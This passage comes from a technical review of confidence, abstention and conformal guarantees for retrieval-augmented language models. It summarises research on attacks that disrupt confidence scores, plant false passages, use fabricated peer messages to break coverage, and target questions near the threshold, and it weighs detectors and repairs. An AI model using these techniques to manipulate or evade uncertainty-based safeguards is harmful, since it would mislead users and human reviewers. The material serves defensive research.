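Zhou and colleagues then tried several kinds of refusal training. R-tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it got wrong without passages. The other two methods in the table below include passages in the training examples. The table shows results with ten irrelevant passages. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper refusals.

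| Training | Brier score | Overall accuracy | Declined despite knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| R-tuning | 0.408 | 45.7% | 67.8% |
| Irrelevant passages, refusing unknown questions | 0.216 | 62.0% | 27.0% |
| Mixed passages, always answering | 0.189 | 43.0% | 0% |

The model with the best Brier score never refused to answer. R-tuning raised overall accuracy, but it worsened calibration and made the model decline about two-thirds of the questions it could have answered. A developer who checked only one of these measures could choose the wrong model.

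Zhou and colleagues got their best results by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without passages before deciding whether to use the passages, rely on memory or abstain. For the model trained on irrelevant passages, this raised overall accuracy from 67.3% with a single threshold to 72.9%, and cut needless refusals from 46.2% to 17.6%. The method depends on irrelevant and helpful passages affecting uncertainty differently, but a convincing false passage can lower uncertainty just as a helpful one does.

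### Attacks on the score itself

An attacker can make confidence scores less reliable without changing any answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack finds the small pixel changes that most affect confidence, then uses them to lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones. If a change would alter the predicted label, the attack halves the change and checks the label again.

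An attack with full access to EfficientNetB0, a standard image classifier, left its accuracy at 77.67% but raised its selective risk (the error rate among the predictions it doesn't withhold), averaged over all answer rates, from 6.9% to 55.3%. Almost all of its most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. A version of the attack that used substitute models and larger changes to the images raised the average risk to 30.1%. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have detected either attack.

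The attacker must know which predictions are wrong, and Galil and El-Yaniv describe this requirement as a weakness for large-scale attacks. It is less of an obstacle in RAG, because people who plant false answers know they are false. But they can only influence the model through text that a retriever will select, which gives them less precise control than changing pixels.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked language models' stated confidence by swapping words for synonyms, adding typos or removing words, and keeping the changes that lowered it. One such method lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, by an average of 17.6 points where it worked, and changed 42% of the answers that had been correct. On GPT-4o, it lowered confidence on 37.9% of questions and changed 13.3% of the correct answers.

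Appending certain strings of words to the system prompt can also lower confidence on many questions. For Llama-3-8B, strings found by searching for this effect reduced average confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words. The strings changed 56% of the correct answers, but random words changed 45%, so the model's general instability accounts for much of that effect.

These attacks altered the question, the system prompt or the worked examples, none of which a RAG attacker controls. They were also designed only to lower confidence, so they are better evidence about whether an attacker can force a model to abstain than about whether one can force it to answer. Obadinma and Zhu found that common defences mostly failed or made things worse.

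### Can any signal separate true answers from planted ones?

Some signals have distinguished attacked cases from clean ones in some experiments, but none of the studies here shows a signal that reliably distinguishes true answers from planted ones when the attacker can adapt.

Ren and colleagues got good results with D-SCAN, a detector based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. D-SCAN measures how evenly the model spreads its attention across the passages, adjusted for length. Planted passages tended to concentrate attention, which lowers the entropy of the spread. With five passages, an even spread has an entropy of 1.61. If one passage gets 80% of the attention and the others get 5% each, the entropy is 0.78.

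A simple classifier using these and related measurements distinguished poisoned from clean contexts with an AUROC of 0.83–0.93 on three datasets, or 0.80–0.88 when it used one generated answer instead of ten. However, a single attack method produced all the planted passages. The questions also required facts from several documents, which probably spread attention more widely in the clean cases. On a question that needs only one passage, a model's attention might concentrate as strongly on an honest passage as on a planted one.

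D-SCAN also detects the attack when the model resists it and answers correctly. This is useful for finding planted passages, but a system that abstained after every alarm would lose those correct answers. It would also abstain on clean questions that triggered false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean contexts. If an attacker targets 10 of 1,000 questions, the detector flags 9 attacked questions and 99 clean ones.

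Some attacks make models less certain. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "Respond with a wrong, exact answer only" to factual questions. The resulting wrong answers had high uncertainty, perhaps because the instruction didn't specify which wrong answer to give. A passage that names a specific wrong answer, such as Anne Archer, leaves the model much less choice. Classifiers using uncertainty scores detected a specific known attack with an average AUROC of up to about 0.95, but detecting attacks in general was still difficult.

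Probes may do better if their training examples separate truth from the answer the context favours. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, adding labelled examples of this kind let a probe recover the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in one model's final layer. The experiment didn't involve planted passages, and the result may not carry over to other tasks. A probe also can't recover a fact the model never learned.

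Evidence on current frontier models is scarce. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, notes that most earlier work on misleading evidence measured accuracy rather than confidence. Ren, Liu and Zhou and their colleagues all ran their confidence experiments on small open models, partly because commercial models rarely expose the internal data that several of these methods need. Larger models may resist more false passages, but detection did not improve steadily with size when Ren and colleagues asked models directly whether a context contained poison. Qwen2.5-7B scored an AUROC of 0.79–0.85, while Qwen3-30B scored 0.54–0.57.

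## What does a conformal guarantee promise, and what does exchangeability require?

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold that keeps a system's error rate below a limit set by the developer, however poor the system's confidence scores are. In its basic form, the system outputs a list of candidate answers, called a prediction set. This set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. Poor scores make the sets longer but don't lower coverage. The method assumes nothing about the model, but it needs the calibration examples and future questions to be exchangeable, and an attacker can make that assumption false.

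### How 99 examples give 90% coverage

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, gives each candidate answer a score that is higher when the answer fits worse. Suppose the score is 1 minus the share of a model's samples that give that answer. In the earlier example, six of ten samples named Tami Lynn, three named a second singer and one named a third, so the three answers have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.

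The developer takes 99 calibration questions, computes the score of the correct answer to each, and uses the 90th smallest of these scores as the threshold. For a new question, the prediction set contains every candidate that scores at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains Tami Lynn and the second singer.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give several proofs that this works. The simplest uses only ranks:

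1. Add the score of the new question's correct answer, which nobody knows yet, to the 99 calibration scores. This makes 100 scores.
2. If the scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on. Each rank has a probability of 1 in 100.
3. The new score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower. At rank 91, there are 90 calibration scores below it, including the threshold.
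4. The prediction set therefore contains the correct answer with probability 90/100.

With n calibration examples and an acceptable miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If no scores are tied, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1/(n + 1) higher. For example, with 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90 and coverage is exactly 90%. Ties can push coverage higher, and scores based on ten samples will often tie.

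The formula needs n + 1 rather than n to guarantee the target coverage. With ten calibration examples and a 90% target, it gives the 10th smallest score, for coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Using n would give the 9th, for coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than nine examples, k is larger than n, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

### The step that an attacker breaks

A sequence of examples is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. The developer must also choose how to compute the scores before looking at the calibration examples. Using those examples to choose between two models can invalidate the guarantee.

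In a RAG system, each example consists of a question, its retrieved passages and the correct answer, so changing only the passages can break exchangeability.

An attacker who acts after calibration breaks step 2. The other steps are only counting and remain true. Suppose a planted page makes all ten samples name Anne Archer. The score of the correct answer, Tami Lynn, rises from 0.4 to 1, the highest possible value. The prediction set therefore shrinks from two answers to only Anne Archer, which makes the system look more certain. An attacker who could do this to every question would reduce coverage to zero without changing the model, the threshold or the calibration set.

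An attack that begins before calibration can leave the guarantee intact. Suppose the developer draws calibration questions from the same stream as later ones and labels them correctly, and the attack continues at the same rate. Planted passages then affect both groups alike, so the scores are still exchangeable and coverage stays at 90%. But the correct answers now have worse scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets longer. If ten of the 99 correct answers score 1, the threshold is also 1, and the system can't exclude any answer. If it abstains whenever several answers remain, it will abstain on everything. If the same passages arrive only after calibration, they can cause wrong answers instead.

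### From prediction sets to abstention

A system could answer only when the prediction set contains a single candidate, but the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone. Suppose 90 of 100 sets contain the correct answer and 40 sets have only one candidate. All ten misses could be among those 40, making a quarter of the system's answers wrong. Open-ended questions also have too many possible answers to list.

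Conformal abstention sets the threshold for answering directly. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, take a model's main answer, sample ten more, and have the model judge how many agree with it. The system abstains if agreement is below a threshold λ. Its loss is 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The developer picks the smallest λ for which

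n/(n + 1) · L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where L(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this allows at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set, since (9 + 1)/100 = 0.1. The probability that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 10%.

This rule applies the method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The proof uses a hypothetical threshold λ′, chosen so that all 100 losses, including the new question's, average at most 10%. Under exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at λ′ is also at most 10%. The developer doesn't know the new loss, so the term 1/(n + 1) covers the worst case, a loss of 1. This makes the real threshold at least as strict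 as λ′, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss. An attack after calibration breaks this proof at the same point as before, because the new question is no longer like a random pick from the 100.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro on scheduling puzzles, without retrieved documents. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration examples, the system answered 8.2% of test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. With only 15 calibration examples, the rule allows no errors during calibration, and the system abstained on 49.5%.

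The guarantee also depends on how the developer decides which answers are wrong. In this experiment, a language model graded each answer against the reference answer. Using a hand-checked sample, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculated that this grading could understate the true error rate by up to five percentage points on average.

### Errors among all questions and errors among answers

Conformal abstention limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. Selective risk, which counts only the questions that the system answers, matters more to a user who has received an answer. In this invented example, an attacker makes a system decline 70 of the 81 questions it would have answered correctly:

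| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81 | 9 | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| After | 11 | 9 | 80 | 9% | 45% |

The attack makes the system nearly useless, but the system still meets a target of answering at most 10% of all questions wrongly. A system that always abstains would meet any such target, so conformal abstention doesn't protect against forced abstentions.

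The two measures can also differ without an attacker. In the Gemini experiment, a version that used token probabilities answered 8.4% of questions wrongly, within the 10% target. But it abstained on 21.9%, so about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. The version based on agreement got about 9.3% of its answers wrong.

Conformal risk control can't use selective risk directly as its loss, because a stricter threshold sometimes raises selective risk. In the earlier ten-question system, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes the correct answer to question 5 and raises selective risk from 20% to 25%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that when a loss can rise like this, its expected value can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever target the developer sets.

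Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to bound the error among answers instead. They first choose a threshold that fixes the answer rate. If the target answer rate is a, the rank argument puts the real rate between a and a + 1/(n + 1). They then use Bayes' rule to derive

P(right | system answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (a + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n

where c is the number of calibration answers that are right, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of right answers that the threshold keeps. Suppose a model gets 600 of 999 calibration questions right, the system answers half of all questions, and the threshold keeps at least 75% of the right answers. The bound is then 0.75/0.501 × 600/999, or about 90%.

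The derivation treats c/n as the model's true accuracy, but c/n is only an estimate from the calibration set. With 999 examples, it could easily be off by 1.5 percentage points, which would move the bound by about two percentage points. I'd therefore treat the result as a good estimate, not a strict guarantee. The limits on the answer rate don't have this problem and, unusually, they cover needless abstention as well as error. They also require exchangeability, so an attacker who arrives later can still push the answer rate down.

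The "geometry" in the title refers to the uncertainty score. A model's feed-forward layers store much of its factual knowledge. The score reflects how much these layers contribute to the model's internal representation of the text, how far they rotate it, and how closely the result resembles the representations behind correct answers. On Natural Questions, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for a score based on token probabilities. On average across six datasets, 75.0% of the system's answers were right. None of these tests included planted passages.

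*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has a firmer bound on the error among answers. It is designed for a system that tries to answer from memory, turns to retrieval if it is too uncertain, and abstains if it is still too uncertain. Each of the two stages has its own threshold. The method tests pairs of thresholds with the same kind of binomial calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for single thresholds, and it also spreads the allowed probability of failure over the tests. For a single pair that releases 100 calibration answers, a 10% target error rate and a 5% chance of failure allow at most four wrong answers.

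The guarantee is that, with high probability over the choice of calibration set, the error rate among the system's answers stays below the target. It requires independent draws from one distribution, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability. Planted passages can affect every question except those the system answers from memory, because it retrieves nothing for them.

### Guarantees for claims and passages

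A long answer may contain both true and false claims, so a system can abstain from part of it. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those with low scores. Suppose an answer has four claims with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and only the third is false. To remove the false claim, the filter must delete every claim that scores 0.60 or less, including the true fourth one, so this answer's calibration score is 0.60. The developer computes the calibration score for 99 answers and uses the 90th smallest as the cut-off for new ones.

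At least 90% of filtered answers should then contain no false claims, which is stronger than having 90% of claims correct. An answer with every claim deleted counts as a success, so this guarantee doesn't limit abstention either. A claim counts as false if a reference text doesn't support it. Xu and colleagues object that an answer can pass such a test and still be incomplete or misleading. If a developer used retrieved passages as the reference, a claim copied from a planted passage would count as true.

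TRAQ also applies conformal prediction to RAG, calibrating the retriever and the language model separately. For example, it might retrieve enough passages to include a relevant one 95% of the time, then generate enough answers to include a correct one 95% of the time when a relevant passage is present. The two failure rates add up to at most 10%, so the final set contains a correct answer at least 90% of the time. The set may also contain false answers, so a user still has to choose which answer to believe.

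C-RAG takes a fixed configuration, such as a particular model with five retrieved passages, and measures its average loss on calibration prompts. It uses this average to compute an upper limit on the average loss for future prompts. The limit helps a developer decide whether to deploy the system, but it doesn't identify which questions the system should decline.

Conformal context filtering removes low-scoring text from the passages before the model reads them. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, split documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scored how well each one matched the question. They used a language model to label the calibration snippets as relevant or not, then set the threshold from the scores of the relevant ones. With a 90% coverage target, a filter based on embeddings removed 35% of the text on one dataset, and a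 measure of factual quality went from 0.69 to 0.70.

| Method | What it guarantees | Which cases the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal factuality | A filtered answer has no unsupported claim, with probability at least 1 − α | New prompts exchangeable with the calibration prompts, including their answers and reference texts |
| TRAQ | The answer set contains a correct answer, with probability at least 1 − α | New questions and retrieved passages exchangeable with those used for calibration |
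| C-RAG | Average loss is below a computed limit, with high probability over calibration sets | Prompts and retrieved texts from the calibration distribution, with the same configuration |
| Context filtering | The filter keeps a relevant snippet, with probability at least 1 − α | Relevant snippets exchangeable with the relevant calibration snippets |

Like the sufficiency check discussed earlier, even a perfect context filter would keep a false passage that appears to answer the question. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many irrelevant snippets get through. Exchangeability is doubtful here even without an attacker, because snippets retrieved for the same question resemble one another more than they resemble snippets for a new question. Chakraborty and colleagues used different topics for calibration and testing, and coverage still met its targets.

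### Marginal and conditional coverage

All the coverage guarantees so far are marginal, meaning they average over questions and possible calibration sets. Conditional coverage, which is the coverage for a particular kind of question or a particular calibration set, can be much lower.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are about well-known subjects and 100 are about obscure ones. If coverage is 95% for the first group and 45% for the second, overall coverage is (855 + 45)/1,000, or 90%. An attacker who concentrates on obscure subjects is targeting the group where the system is already wrong most often.

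Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. If examples within each group are exchangeable, every group gets its own 90% guarantee. Each group also needs enough calibration data, because a group with fewer than nine examples can't exclude any answer at a 90% target. A developer could group questions by the source of their passages, such as an open forum or a curated archive, so that a low error rate on the archive wouldn't hide a high one on the forum. The forum's guarantee would still fail if an attacker planted pages there after calibration, and so would the archive's if the attacker got in there.

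Guaranteeing coverage within smaller groups of questions comes closer to guaranteeing it for each question, but no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without further assumptions or prediction sets too large to be useful.

Coverage also varies with the calibration set. A developer calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of questions, so an unlucky sample affects all of them. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates show that when examples are independent and their scores have no ties, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about three percentage points, and roughly one calibration set in six gives coverage below 87%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about one point. A developer who has only 99 examples can more cautiously use the 94th smallest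 score as the threshold instead of the 90th, which gives coverage of at least 90% for about 94% of calibration sets.

### Corrections for small changes

Even without an attacker, future questions rarely match the calibration set exactly. If only the mix of inputs changes, a developer can correct for it by weighting the calibration examples. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each score by its input's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the calibration data. Suppose a calibration set has 80 general questions and 20 medical ones, but future questions will be split evenly. Each general question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each medical one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

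The correction reduces precision. As *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. The usual estimate of that size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 100²/156.25, so the 100 weighted examples give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

Weighting assumes that the correct answer depends on the input in the same way before and after the shift. Planted passages violate this assumption, as in the earlier comparison of two worlds with the same context, and no weight on the input can correct for that. The standard method also requires that the shift not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. An attacker who revises a page until it gets past the threshold is responding indirectly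 to that data, because the threshold is computed from it.

Weighting can also cause abstentions. In weighted conformal risk control, a new input with a very high weight counts as a large possible loss. If the calibration weights add up to 100 and the target is 10%, any input with a weight above about 11 forces the system to abstain. An attacker who wrote passages unlike anything in the calibration set could therefore make a correctly weighted system abstain.

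If nobody knows how the data have changed, a developer can still limit how much coverage has been lost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that

coverage gap ≤ Σ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

The coverage gap is how far coverage falls below its target. Z is the sequence of calibration examples plus the new one, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new example and the i-th calibration example swapped. d is the total variation distance between their distributions. The developer fixes the weights wᵢ, each between 0 and 1, in advance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so the gap is zero. If the data drift over time, the developer can give older examples less weight.

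Suppose all the examples are independent, and the distance between the distribution of new examples and that of the 99 calibration examples is 0.05. With equal weights of 1, the bound allows a gap of up to 9.7 percentage points, so coverage is at least 80.3%. If the calibration examples all come from one distribution and only the new example comes from a different one, a simpler argument shows that the gap is at most the distance, or 5 points.

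Both figures are averages over new questions. An attacker who alters the passages for 5% of questions moves the overall distribution by at most 0.05, so overall coverage is still at least 85%, but coverage on the altered questions can be zero.

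## What happens to conformal guarantees when the context is shifted or attacked?

A conformal guarantee can fail with no visible sign when an attacker controls part of the context. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set thresholds for 90% coverage using models that answered questions on their own. They then gave the models fabricated messages, supposedly from other AI models, that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell to 74%, although the questions, models and thresholds stayed the same.

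### Shifts without an attacker

Coverage also falls when the data change without an attack. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that returns one set of passages supporting a claim and another contradicting it. On VitaminC, the fact-checking benchmark that supplied the calibration data, coverage stayed within 3.0 percentage points of the target for supporting passages and 5.4 for contradicting ones. On FEVER, a different fact-checking dataset, coverage fell short of the target by up to 12.7 points.

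Even a change in which model writes the answers can break a conformal guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal factuality, which deletes low-scoring claims from a long answer. They used biographies based on Wikipedia pages, competition maths problems and real Google searches. The calibration data came either from the small model that wrote the test answers or from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 data, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially at strict targets, and the drop was largest on maths.

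Some scorers that check each claim against the reference text seemed to withstand the mismatch when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims. They did worse with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B. Each calibration set had only 50 examples. At a 90% target, coverage from a set that size varies by about four points through chance alone, so only the larger shortfalls are good evidence of a mismatch.

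Jia and colleagues, who developed BalanceRAG, accept that its thresholds may need updating if the questions, the document collection or the model change substantially, and they suggest recalibrating periodically. Periodic recalibration suits gradual change, but an attacker can alter the collection the day after each update.

### Six peers with the same wrong answer

Hu and Su used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took multiple-choice questions from a school science test (ARC-Challenge) and a set designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each option's score was 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it.

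One experiment set the conformal threshold on a random half of the questions, without any peer answers in the prompt. For the other half, it added six lines of peer answers after each question, such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)", and measured how often the prediction set still contained the correct answer. It repeated this over 2,000 random splits.

| What the peers said | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target |
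|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| All gave the same wrong answer | 73.9% | 86.4% |
| Gave a mix of answers | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| All gave the correct answer | 94.1% | 99.8% |

Giving one of the peers a title such as "lab supervisor" made almost no difference. At a 99% target, coverage didn't fall, but only because the prediction sets contained nearly every option. In a broader test with six models and seven kinds of task, peers who gave wrong answers lowered coverage from its 90% target to 69.8%. Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, from 87.7% to 62.3%.

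Hu and Su use the term "score-mechanism shift" for cases where the mix of questions stays the same but the surrounding text changes the score a model gives to a particular answer. A planted passage should have the same kind of effect, because a RAG system also computes its scores from text that an attacker may have written. Hu and Su point out the similarity but didn't test it.

They also give an identity for the lost coverage. Let s₀ be the correct answer's score when the model answers alone, s₁ its score with peers, and τ the threshold. Then

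coverage lost = P(s₀ ≤ τ < s₁) − P(s₁ ≤ τ < s₀)

The fall in coverage equals the share of cases in which peers remove the correct answer from the prediction set, minus the share in which they add it. In one run, wrong peers removed it in 19.8% of cases and added it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 points, from 90.1% to 73.5%. When the peers were all correct, they removed it in 3.9% of cases and added it in 7.3%, so coverage rose by 3.4 points.

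The identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any attack, including planted passages. It also explains why a large change in confidence can be harmless while a small one does damage. Suppose the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.10. A correct answer that falls from 0.99 to 0.30 stays in the set, even if the model now ranks another answer higher, but one that falls from 0.12 to 0.09 drops out.

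### Attacking the questions near the threshold

An attacker can do more harm by choosing questions whose correct answers barely make it into the set. To measure this, Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and calibrated the result as a single system. When the peers were wrong, its overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. The table groups the questions by how much probability the system gave the correct answer before any peers appeared.

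| Probability of the correct answer, without peers | Coverage, no peers | Coverage, wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of questions | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next 10% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| Next 20% | 100% | 70.7% |
| Next 30% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Highest 30% | 100% | 97.3% |

The second row has the largest loss. In the first row, the system had already excluded most of the correct answers, so the attack could remove few more. Coverage there even rose, because the peers drew probability away from the system's own wrong answer and some of that probability went to the correct one.

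The size of the drop in the second row is uncertain because each split of the 300 questions tested about 15 from this group, and coverage varied by around 20 points between splits. The direction is more certain, since coverage in the corresponding group fell for each model, by 10 points for Mistral and 51 for Qwen.

A real attacker wouldn't know the correct answers and so couldn't sort questions this way. Hu and Su tried three ways of choosing 10% of the questions without them:

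- An attacker who could see the system's confidence chose the questions it was least sure about. Coverage on those fell from 92.2% to 51.9%.
- An attacker who could see only the prediction sets chose the questions with the longest ones. Coverage fell by 37.9 points.
- An attacker who never used the system chose the questions that another model, Qwen2.5-32B, found hardest. Coverage fell by 36.4 points.

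Attacking a random 10% caused a 14.3-point drop on the chosen questions. The third attacker is the most worrying for RAG, because someone who plants web pages may have no access to the private system that retrieves them.

The first attack lowered overall coverage from 90.1% to 86.0%, a drop that would be hard to notice. Even if coverage were still 90%, a developer who checked 100 sets by hand would find the correct answer in 86 or fewer of them about one time in eight.

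### Acting when only one answer remains

Some systems use the size of the conformal prediction set to decide whether to abstain. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models debate a question over four rounds and state a probability for each option. Their system averages the probabilities and forms a prediction set. It acts on the answer if the set contains only one, passes the answers to a person if there are several, and triggers a full review if the set is empty.

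This policy is meant to catch cases in which discussion leads the models to agree on a wrong answer. Of 4,158 test questions, 586 ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer. With a 95% coverage target, the policy sent 81.9% of these to a person, along with 31.9% of the questions on which the models agreed on the correct answer. Simple confidence thresholds caught between 79% and 80% of the wrong agreements. On maths questions, the policy caught only 11.4% of them.

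Wang and colleagues didn't include an attacker. Hu and Su tested the same policy on their averaged system, which included any option with a probability of at least about 0.10. An invented question shows how it can fail:

| Option | Probability alone | Probability with peers who all say B |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Alone, the system keeps A, B and C and asks a person. With the peers, it keeps only B and acts on it.

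This happened in 12.1% of the cases in which the peers changed the system's top answer from right to wrong, or about eight of the 64 such cases in a typical split. The rate was 0.2% for Gemma alone, 17.5% for Llama, 26.9% for Mistral, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.4% for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. These models are smaller and older than the ones Wang and colleagues used, so the results don't give a failure rate for the original system.

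Needless escalation was a more common effect. The averaged system acted without human review on 44.6% of questions when it had no peers, but on only 9.2% when the peers were wrong. Averaging may explain this. The peers changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers about 76% of the time and Gemma's about 16%, so the average often left both the old answer and the planted one in the set. An attacker who only wanted to overload the human reviewers would have succeeded. The reviewers would also have received worse information, since about a quarter of all sets no longer contained the correct answer.

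### Why the usual repairs fall short

When the mix of questions changes, the standard correction is to weight each calibration example by the ratio of its frequency in the new data to its frequency in the calibration data. Here the mix hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and the threshold stays the same. A developer could instead treat the peer messages as part of the input, but the calibration data contain no peer messages, so calculating the weights would mean dividing by zero. Adding some examples of peer messages wouldn't be enough because, as Hu and Su argue, the attacker can change the messages after seeing the developer's estimate.

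Setting a separate threshold for each model corrected a misleading result but didn't stop the attack. With a shared threshold, Llama's coverage under attack was 99.3%, which made Llama look immune. The other three models gave the correct answer a probability below 0.1% on 12–21% of questions, so to reach 90% coverage, the shared threshold had to keep any option with a probability of at least 0.04%. Llama rarely gives the correct answer a probability lower than that, even under pressure.

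When each model had its own threshold, coverage under attack was about 72% for Llama, about 74% for Mistral, and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, up from 34%. Only Gemma stayed at 90%. Separate thresholds make each model's calibration set more relevant to that model, but every set still consists of answers the model gave alone.

Hu and Su also tried a stricter coverage target and a threshold calibrated on attacked questions. The table gives results for the averaged system when all the peers are wrong. The second column includes only the questions where the peers changed the top answer from right to wrong.

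| Calibration | Acts on the wrong answer | Average set size, of 4 options | Acts alone on any answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without peers, 90% target | 12.1% | 2.4 | 9.2% |
| Without peers, 95% target | 1.9% | 3.3 | 2.6% |
| With wrong peers, 90% target | 2.6% | 3.1 | 3.6% |

The stricter target prevented most of the wrong actions, but coverage on the questions just inside its threshold was still 21 points below 95%.

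Calibrating on attacked questions brought overall coverage back to 90.0%, as expected from the rank argument. Coverage on the worst-affected group rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. This required loosening the probability threshold from about 0.10 to 0.009. The attack had already cut the share of questions on which the system acted alone from 44.6% to 9.2%, and the looser threshold cut it further, to 3.6%.

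Hu and Su argue that this repair is rarely available, because a developer who knew which questions were under attack could discard them. But a developer could apply the looser threshold to every question without identifying any attacks. Clean questions would keep at least the coverage they had, because a looser threshold can only add options, though the system would escalate more of these questions. A stronger attack than the one in the calibration set could still break the guarantee. As future work, Hu and Su suggest calibrating on a mixture of invented peer messages.

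A developer can also choose a model that is harder to sway, but finding one requires testing models under attack. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma were almost equally confident when they answered alone, but peers that gave wrong answers lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.75 for Qwen and 0.15 for Gemma. Across six models, those that changed their answers most often also tended to lose the most coverage (a rank correlation of −0.89 on the main questions and −0.71 on the broader set). Neither confidence nor accuracy without peers reliably predicted this loss. Six models are enough to suggest a ranking but too few to set a safe cut-off.

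### False claims in long answers

A long answer is easier to spoil, because one false claim that passes the filter makes the whole answer count as a failure. Chen and colleagues calibrated the claim filter on normal answers, then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims to resemble mistakes a language model might make, then checked each one and rewrote any that didn't seem plausible enough.

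The share of answers with no false claims fell sharply as the number of replacements rose, on all three datasets and with three scoring models. On maths problems, where changing a single number can make a claim false, it fell rapidly even at 10%.

The drop can be so steep because each added false claim gives the filter another chance to miss one. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, and the filter independently misses each false one with probability 0.1. Replacing 10% of the claims with false ones adds two, and the chance of catching both is 0.9², or 81%. The chance of catching them all falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%, at 25% and to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, at 50%, even though the filter is equally good at judging individual claims in all three cases.

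A very high target made the filter strict enough to remove more of the false claims, but it also removed many true ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried to prepare for the attack by adding false claims to the calibration answers too. They kept the rate of false claims in the test answers at 25% and varied the rate in the calibration answers. With a calibration rate of 10%, the filtered answers were still far below the target. At 25%, they met it, and at 50% the filter was stricter than necessary. A developer would therefore need to guess the attacker's rate or overestimate it.

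Meeting the target this way left many answers empty, especially on maths. The filter had only raised its cut-off, without getting better at recognising false claims, so it also removed true claims with similar scores.

### Empty answers that count as factual

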